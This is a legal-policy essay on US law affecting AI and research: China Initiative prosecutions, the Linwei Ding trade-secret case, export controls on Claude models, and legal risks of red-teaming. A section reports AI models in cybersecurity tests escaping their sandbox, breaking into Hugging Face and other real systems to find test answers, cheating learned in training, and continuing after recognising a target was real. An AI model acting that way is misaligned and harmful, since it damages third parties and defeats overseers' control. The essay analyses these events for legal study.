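The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review compiled its own database, mostly from the department's web page and court records, and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned what the magazine called research integrity, which mostly meant failures to disclose foreign ties. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its page.

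The low conviction rate is weaker evidence against the programme than it looks. Many defendants were hackers or intelligence officers in China, whom American courts will probably never try, and other cases were still open. The mix of charges is a better basis for judging the programme, because the department had presented it as a campaign against espionage and theft.

A department spokesman told the magazine that since November 2018 the department had brought or resolved nine economic espionage prosecutions and seven trade secret cases connected to China, compared with 12 cases of fraud on universities or funding agencies. The department stated on its web page that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of its trade secret cases had some connection to China.

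The lawyer Andrew Kim arrived at a lower figure for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. According to MIT Technology Review, Kim studied economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 and found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China. People of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because Kim counted defendants over 25 years, while the department counted prosecutions and separated espionage from ordinary trade secret theft. Neither includes the grant cases, so even the department's 80 percent does not justify charging professors over grant forms.

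### The effect on scientists of Chinese descent

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues measured how scientists reacted to the Initiative. They first used a database of academic papers to follow scientists with Chinese names who had begun their careers in the United States, and counted those whose later papers listed an address abroad. The number who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of them who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

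Xie and colleagues then analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. They answered between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.
- 42 percent were afraid to conduct research.
- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.

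Among the scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent cited fear of making a mistake on a form, a sensible fear given Hu's case.

The survey probably overstates the alarm among scientists. It was run by the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF), which campaigned against the programme, and worried scientists had more reason to reply. The answers also came in during the weeks around Lieber's conviction and the collapse of Chen's case, and nobody had asked the same questions before 2018. The departure figures avoid these problems but don't show why scientists left. Departures were already increasing before the programme began, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted moves in 2020 and 2021. Together, the survey and the departure figures make it likely that the prosecutions drove some scientists away, but they don't show how many.

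### The end of the programme

Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. WFDD (2022) reported that civil rights groups had complained of a climate of fear among Asian Americans. Scientists had told the department that the grant cases were discouraging research. Olsen defended the prosecutors' motives and did not mention the cases they had lost. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022) noted that the decision followed several prominent defeats.

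Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy covering Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. The most important change for academics was a new review of research cases. His division would supervise these cases and consider materiality, the evidence of intent and the connection to national or economic security. It could then choose a civil or administrative remedy instead of prosecution. It would count in scientists' favour if they had voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and settled the matter with the agency. Hu, Chen and Tao would all have had a good argument under this review. But defendants could not enforce the policy, just as they could not enforce the department's promises to security researchers and cryptocurrency developers.

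The department continued to pursue cases it had already brought. Tao's trial opened the next month, and Lieber was sentenced more than a year later. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Olsen five days after the speech to object, citing the 80 percent figure.

Congress and the White House have made the disclosure rules clearer. A law passed at the start of 2021 requires applicants for federal research money to disclose all their current and pending support, including foreign support, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people on federally funded projects from joining recruitment schemes it classes as malign. Clearer rules help honest applicants avoid mistakes, and they would also make it harder for a future defendant to argue, as Hu and Chen could, that the rule did not plainly cover him.

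### Attempts to revive it

House Republicans tried to bring the programme back through the budget. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending bill whose accompanying report included an instruction to the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, defended the text as a necessary answer to China. Democrats Chu and Hirono objected in a letter to the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees. More than 1,000 professors, researchers and other supporters joined the campaign against it, according to AASF's *Community Victory* (2026). Negotiators removed the instruction in January 2026.

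The final bill does not forbid such a programme either. Sessions created the original without asking Congress, and another attorney general could do the same.

Prosecutors can also bring the same kinds of charges without a programme like the China Initiative. Under the initiative, they charged Zaosong Zheng, a Chinese researcher stopped at Boston airport with 21 vials of biological material. He pleaded guilty to making false statements, and a judge sentenced him to time served. In 2025, agents in Detroit questioned Chengxuan Han for hours after her flight. She was a Chinese scientist on her way to a one-year job at a University of Michigan lab, and she had illegally shipped biological material to the United States that posed no threat to the public. She spent three months in jail before a judge decided this was enough, saying she did not seem to be one of the "bad actors" agents were right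 to look for (AP's *Judge says 3 months in jail are enough for Chinese scientist* (2025)).

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

The government has since turned its attention to AI companies. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains large AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's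 *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Agents arrested Ding in March 2024. Prosecutors eventually charged him with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison and requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

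Ding argued before trial that he could not be a spy because no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute did not require sponsorship (Courthouse News). But he also said at a hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*).

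In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The best evidence for espionage came from the autumn of 2023, when he praised China's AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent scheme in Shanghai. In his application he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. But he had finished uploading the files months earlier, and Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). Ding had also downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after the talent application, but prosecutors had not told the jury that this download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this with a few sentences.

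On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left the trade secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it is fine, since selling it computing power usually does both, but the statute depends on what the thief intended or knew when he stole.

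On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

On 19 October, despite Ding's acquittal on espionage charges, the State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up, Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs programmes for entrepreneurs, and on three related entities. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The law behind the sanctions covers foreign people and companies that take part in, or profit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government is involved, so Ding's remaining convictions were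 enough. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) nevertheless described him as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had overturned that verdict.

Ding's case is very different from Hu's. Ding took thousands of pages that belonged to his employer and planned to build a company on them, which is nothing like a researcher publishing her own work. AI staff who change jobs run a more ordinary risk. Someone who keeps a former employer's training code and uses it at a competitor could face the same trade secret charge, whatever country the competitor is in.

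Prosecutors have also charged an engineer at OpenAI. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, on 9 October 2026 and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, staff found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted, and the offence does not require proof that he acted for a foreign government. Senior officials still presented the arrest as a matter of national security in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

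### Chinese limits on travel by AI staff

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about Chinese AI, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage. They believed it had done so with Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei finance chief, whom Canadian police arrested in 2018 at American request in a case listed under the China Initiative.

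The next month The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a published rule that an engineer could challenge.

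## AI safety testing after the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A week and a half after OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic disclosed that its own models had done something similar to three other organisations. Unlike Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files on purpose, testers now have to ask whether they could be guilty of a break-in that nobody chose to commit.

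### What the two companies disclosed

The test, called ExploitGym, gave the models 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that stop the public versions from helping with dangerous hacking. It had also cut them off from the open internet, but they got around that restriction and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

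*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. About 700 agents took part, each a copy of one of the models working on its own task. They obtained some private data and got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was behind it, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

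OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer account, called the breach a "warning shot" and blamed it on how the models had learned to work. Training had rewarded some of them for cheating, and they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among them.

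OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that in six of these runs, the earliest from April, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials from a company's systems and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers.

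Anthropic attributed the breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, so Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. This explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, which recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic regarded the breaches as mainly an operational failure, whereas OpenAI accepted that its models had misbehaved.

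### Who accessed the computers

A person commits the basic CFAA offence by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Two of these four elements are easy to prove here, because Hugging Face's servers are protected computers and the agents took data from them. Lack of authorisation is almost as easy to prove, since the agents used other people's credentials, much as the Morris worm guessed other people's passwords.

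The statute punishes people and companies, so a model cannot be the defendant. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that when an AI agent enters a computer, a person does the accessing. This seems to rule out the argument that nobody accessed Hugging Face, but it is much less helpful in identifying who did. The candidates include the engineer who started the run, the manager who approved it and the company itself.

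*Morris* is most useful to a prosecutor on the question of who chose the target. Morris did not choose the 6,000 computers his worm entered and could not control it once he released it, but he was still the one who accessed them. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis of the breaches, cite the case to show that a program's creator can be guilty even when the program causes damage "without further direction from its creator". On that reasoning, it does not matter that the agents chose Hugging Face themselves.

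### Whose intent counts

Morris lost his appeal because he intended his worm to enter strangers' computers, even though he did not intend the harm. By every published account, OpenAI's staff did not intend their models to enter anyone else's computers. They had tried to keep the models off the internet. An engineer whose model escapes a test seems less like Morris than like the people Congress wanted to protect in 1986, who accidentally access someone else's files.

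Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA lawsuit go ahead over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. But Porsche, like Morris, intended the access and misjudged its consequences.

A prosecutor might have a slightly stronger case over Anthropic's tests. Anthropic told Claude to break into another machine and set no limits on where Claude could look, so the company certainly intended some access. But it thought the machine was a simulated one that it was entitled to attack. The offence requires intent to gain *unauthorised* access, and a tester who attacks the wrong computer by honest mistake does not have that intent.

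The models' recorded reasoning would be damning if a person had written it. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face reasoned that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", and Opus 4.7 knew that it was in a real system. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Under existing law a company's intent comes from its employees, and a court would have to extend that rule a long way to treat a model's reasoning as the company's own state of mind. I expect judges to leave that change to Congress, particularly in a criminal case, where they usually resolve doubts about a statute in the defendant's favour.

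### Whether the tests were reckless

Cohen and colleagues think the most plausible charge is the middle damage offence, which covers reckless damage. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it tells a very capable model to attack software, switches off the safeguards and leaves some connection to the outside world.

The argument overlooks that the offence of recklessly causing damage, like the strict-liability offence, requires intentional access. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. A company that runs a very careless test but never intends its models to leave the test environment has therefore probably committed none of the three damage offences.

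Even if a court got past that problem, the evidence on recklessness would be mixed. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, and a team at the company noticed. Days before the attack, heavy agent activity crashed the service that the agents later used to get out, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the unreleased model had escaped from its test environment at other times, though OpenAI did not say when. Anthropic had also reported an escape by one of its models.

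OpenAI can answer that the people who restarted the tests did not know what the other team had seen, or did not understand its importance. They had also fixed the faults they knew about. That sounds more like negligence, and so does the claim by California's attorney general that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", since a reasonable person could foresee a risk that the defendant did not. Anthropic's position is stronger, because neither it nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand would have helped.

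Anyone who ran such a test after July 2026 would find it harder to plead ignorance. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record is a good defence if the precautions were sensible, but otherwise it shows that somebody saw the danger, as Justice Otani thought Kaneko's warnings showed that he had.

### Executive Order 14409 and the investigations

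On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data that someone then uses unlawfully.

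The section creates no new offences, as Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) points out, and a President could not create any by order. Cohen and colleagues go too far when they write that companies may now face criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". Prosecutors have to prove the same things as before. The order may make them more willing to open a case, but its heading is "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and a laboratory that loses control of a test is not obviously a criminal actor.

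By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone who works for them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to Bailey (2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). The FBI knew of the attack but declined to comment to Forlini, so it is unknown whether the bureau investigated OpenAI.

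The public inquiries have come from states and from Congress, and they are civil or political:

- In August 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents. MLex (2026) reports that they suspected breaches of consumer protection and data privacy law.
- Alabama, one of the 15, opened its own investigation on 24 August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
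- In September Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported.
- Delaware's Department of Justice served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
- California sued on 16 November.

California claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public that a court can order someone to end. It also accuses the company of deceiving people about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents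 more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported 27 cases. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's anti-hacking law. It is asking for a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers, but not for money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, explains that the group also cites a state law, AB 316, which prevents a company from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. AB 316 does not establish the intent that a federal criminal charge would require.

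Hugging Face is not a party to that case but could bring its own CFAA lawsuit. It would face the same question about whether the access was intentional, and the 2001 bar on suits over negligently designed software might also help OpenAI. Hugging Face has so far chosen to work with OpenAI on the investigation instead. The government could still prosecute without Hugging Face's support, as it did in the Sklyarov case after Adobe withdrew its backing.

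### The company and its employees

Under American law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors therefore need a guilty employee, or something close to one. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of different Bank of New England employees as the bank's own. Under that approach, what one OpenAI team had seen in May would count as the company's knowledge in July. Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' intent this way.

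An employee's liability depends only on what he himself did, knew and intended. An engineer who set up the ExploitGym runs and believed that the models were isolated has a very strong defence, even if his employer ignored warnings that never reached him. None of the civil cases names an employee.

A researcher's legal position would change if he saw an agent inside a stranger's network and left it running to see what happened. Prosecutors could then argue that the access was intentional from that moment, or that he was aiding it. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there knew about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. Deleting the logs afterwards, or lying about them to federal agents, would be a separate crime and far easier to prove than the break-in.

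The good-faith research policy doesn't fit these events well, because it protects people who access a computer solely to test or fix a security flaw, and OpenAI was testing its models rather than Hugging Face's security. A sensible prosecutor would still give weight to the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do before others had them.

Prosecutors also have a practical reason for restraint. Bailey notes that none of the laws on advanced AI in California, Illinois and New York would have required OpenAI to report the breach. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. If prosecutors built a case from reports like these, other laboratories' lawyers might well advise against looking for such incidents.

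### Terms of service and account bans

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford lawyers and know whom to call at the companies their models broke into. Many outside testers of their models are academics, journalists or hobbyists with ordinary paid accounts. The same law applies to these testers if an agent they run escapes, but they more often have trouble with the provider.

Providers' terms usually forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce harmful material, which is most of what red teaming involves. Since *Van Buren*, breaching such terms is unlikely to be a crime in itself. A tester who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer has not entered a part of the computer that was closed to her, although she might do so by accessing other users' conversations. The provider can still sue her for breach of contract, and it can close her account without going to court.

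Some AI companies have banned or warned people who tested their models. In January 2024 Reid Southen, a film artist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. They wrote that Midjourney banned Southen after his first results, and again when he opened a new account. That September OpenAI warned users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran a programme at Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in AI models.

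Companies cannot easily tell a tester from an attacker, because both type the same things. Hugging Face ran into this problem during the breach, when it tried to use Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack and they refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. Its staff turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run themselves.

### Copyright law and the 2024 exemption decision

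Researchers also worried about section 1201, which bans bypassing technical protections and which film studios had used against Corley. If a model's filters control access to copyrighted software, defeating them might break that law, whatever the tester's reasons. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but it was doubtful whether it covered tests for bias or harmful answers, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

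Supporters therefore asked for a new exemption from section 1201 in the three-yearly review that ended in October 2024. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of protecting research into harmful AI outputs. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to suspend accounts, rather than from section 1201, and that an exemption would not change that control.

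The refusal partly favors testers, because it implies that much ordinary red teaming does not fall under section 1201. But a court could disagree with the Register. A tester who writes a program for removing a model's protections and shares it would be in a weaker position, because these exemptions never cover supplying tools. The next review is due to end in 2027.

### Testing for illegal images

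Testing whether a model will generate child sexual abuse images can be a serious crime, however careful the tester is. Federal law bans such images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of a real child, and separately bans obscene drawings and other images of that kind. Possessing them carries up to ten years in prison, and producing or distributing them can carry a minimum of five. The law makes no exception for research or safety testing. It offers a defence only to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, which is useless to a tester who has to try a model many times.

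A company therefore cannot simply prompt its model to find out whether it will produce such images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy researcher at Stanford University, has argued in several works that fear of prosecution discourages companies from testing properly. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of children, she called on Congress in the *New York Times* to protect companies that test their models in good faith.

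In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed. The ruling would hardly help testers, since they work in offices or on company servers, and it left the charges of producing and distributing the images in place.

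The risk that offenders would claim to be researchers is a fair objection to a general exception, but a much weaker one to a defence limited to people the government has approved in advance. Britain chose the limited defence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. American testers have to use indirect methods, such as checking whether a model refuses the request without letting it generate a picture. These can miss failures that a direct test would find.

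### The safe harbour proposal and what followed

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed a letter in support. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith if they followed the rules for reporting flaws. Several companies had already promised not to sue people looking for ordinary security holes, but these promises often did not cover tests of the models' behaviour.

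Companies could object that malicious users would pose as researchers to avoid a ban. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. The companies' promises could not bind a prosecutor, but they would help against a CFAA charge, because access that the owner has permitted is not unauthorised.

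The laboratories have mostly responded with programmes they control. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected testers to look for ways round its safeguards and paid them for what they found. OpenAI ran a similar programme on biological risks in 2025 and bound participants to secrecy. After the breaches of 2026 OpenAI had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine how its models had behaved, and Anthropic arranged for METR to see all its transcripts. These reviews are valuable, and METR and Redwood published their findings on OpenAI, but each company chose its own reviewers, and uninvited testers are little better off than they were in 2024.

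HackerOne's voluntary framework of January 2026 comes closest to the original proposal. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid it. The protection covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a tester's agent got into somebody else's servers, as OpenAI's agents did, the company's promise would not prevent the owner of those servers from taking legal action against her.

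## Export control and the publication of model weights

On 12 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Zimmermann once risked prison under export control law over PGP, but the government had never before used that law to restrict access to an AI model.

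The order did not affect open-weight models, because American export rules exempt most software that anyone can download. But that exemption is only a regulation, and officials and companies spent the rest of the year arguing over whether the government should restrict powerful open models.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos had fewer, and only selected partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

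The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The government never published its evidence, but it and Amazon both had the report on which Anthropic based its tests, so they could have contradicted the company if it was wrong.

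The US government's letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By the time Commerce lifted the rest of the controls, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised to let the government test its most capable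 models before release.

### The "is informed" letter and the law behind it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which each needs a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on one company without changing the list, by privately sending the company an "is informed" letter. The requirement covers certain transactions and applies immediately, without public comment.

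Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

Commerce cited two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first fits the order badly because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter covered people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The second is broader,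 but it still authorises controls on exports, so Commerce also had to show that letting a foreigner use Fable was an export.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of controlled technology or source code. BIS has previously said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but never see the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as something other than an export, and the opinions were still on its website in June.

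Commerce could answer this objection in two ways:

- Foreign laboratories can send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Commerce could argue that access therefore gives away the technology itself. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot.
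- The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks that some of a model's answers could meet this definition. This argument is better, but it would support a ban on particular answers, and the letter banned all foreign use of the models.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that Congress doubted BIS already had this power. The bill is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. The older opinions and the wording of the rule are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Commerce exceeded its authority over ordinary users. Commerce had a much better case for controlling access by Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, though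 Rozenshtein warned that doing so might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

No court decided these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, D.C. Legion had built its platform on Fable and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and that Fable was informational material, which emergency-powers law protects from trade controls. Legion dropped the suit once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. It might well have struggled to win, because Congress has exempted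 export decisions from the statute under which courts usually review federal agencies.

### Weights that anyone can download

Export law fits model weights better than chatbot access, because a person who receives the weights has the technology itself. But the export regulations do not cover weights once they are public. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*). Berkeley Lab's *Publicly Available* explains to the laboratory's scientists that posting material online for anyone counts as making it public.

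The exclusion has two exceptions, neither of which mentions AI. The first, which followed the dispute over PGP, is the notification rule for encryption software. The second, from 2020, covers files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun. Anyone who posts such a file on the internet needs a licence, even if other sites already carry it.

The exclusion depends on the developer giving up control. Some companies call their models open but vet each person who asks for the weights, or forbid users to pass them on. Such weights may not count as published. A safety researcher who shares a dangerous test model only with trusted colleagues could therefore be more exposed under export law than someone who posts the same model for everyone. A separate exclusion covers technology that results from fundamental research and "is intended to be published" (Code of Federal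 Regulations, 2023). It would give her some protection, but not if she had decided to keep the weights private.

Even then she would rarely need a licence, because technology that is subject to the rules but not on the control list can go to most countries without one. She would need one mainly to send it to an embargoed country such as Iran, to someone on a government blacklist, or for a restricted use such as weapons or foreign military intelligence.

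### The weights rule of January 2025

The Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning towards the total. It exempted published weights, so it would have applied to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI but not to most developers of open models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) cautioned that the exemption depended on the terms of a model's licence.

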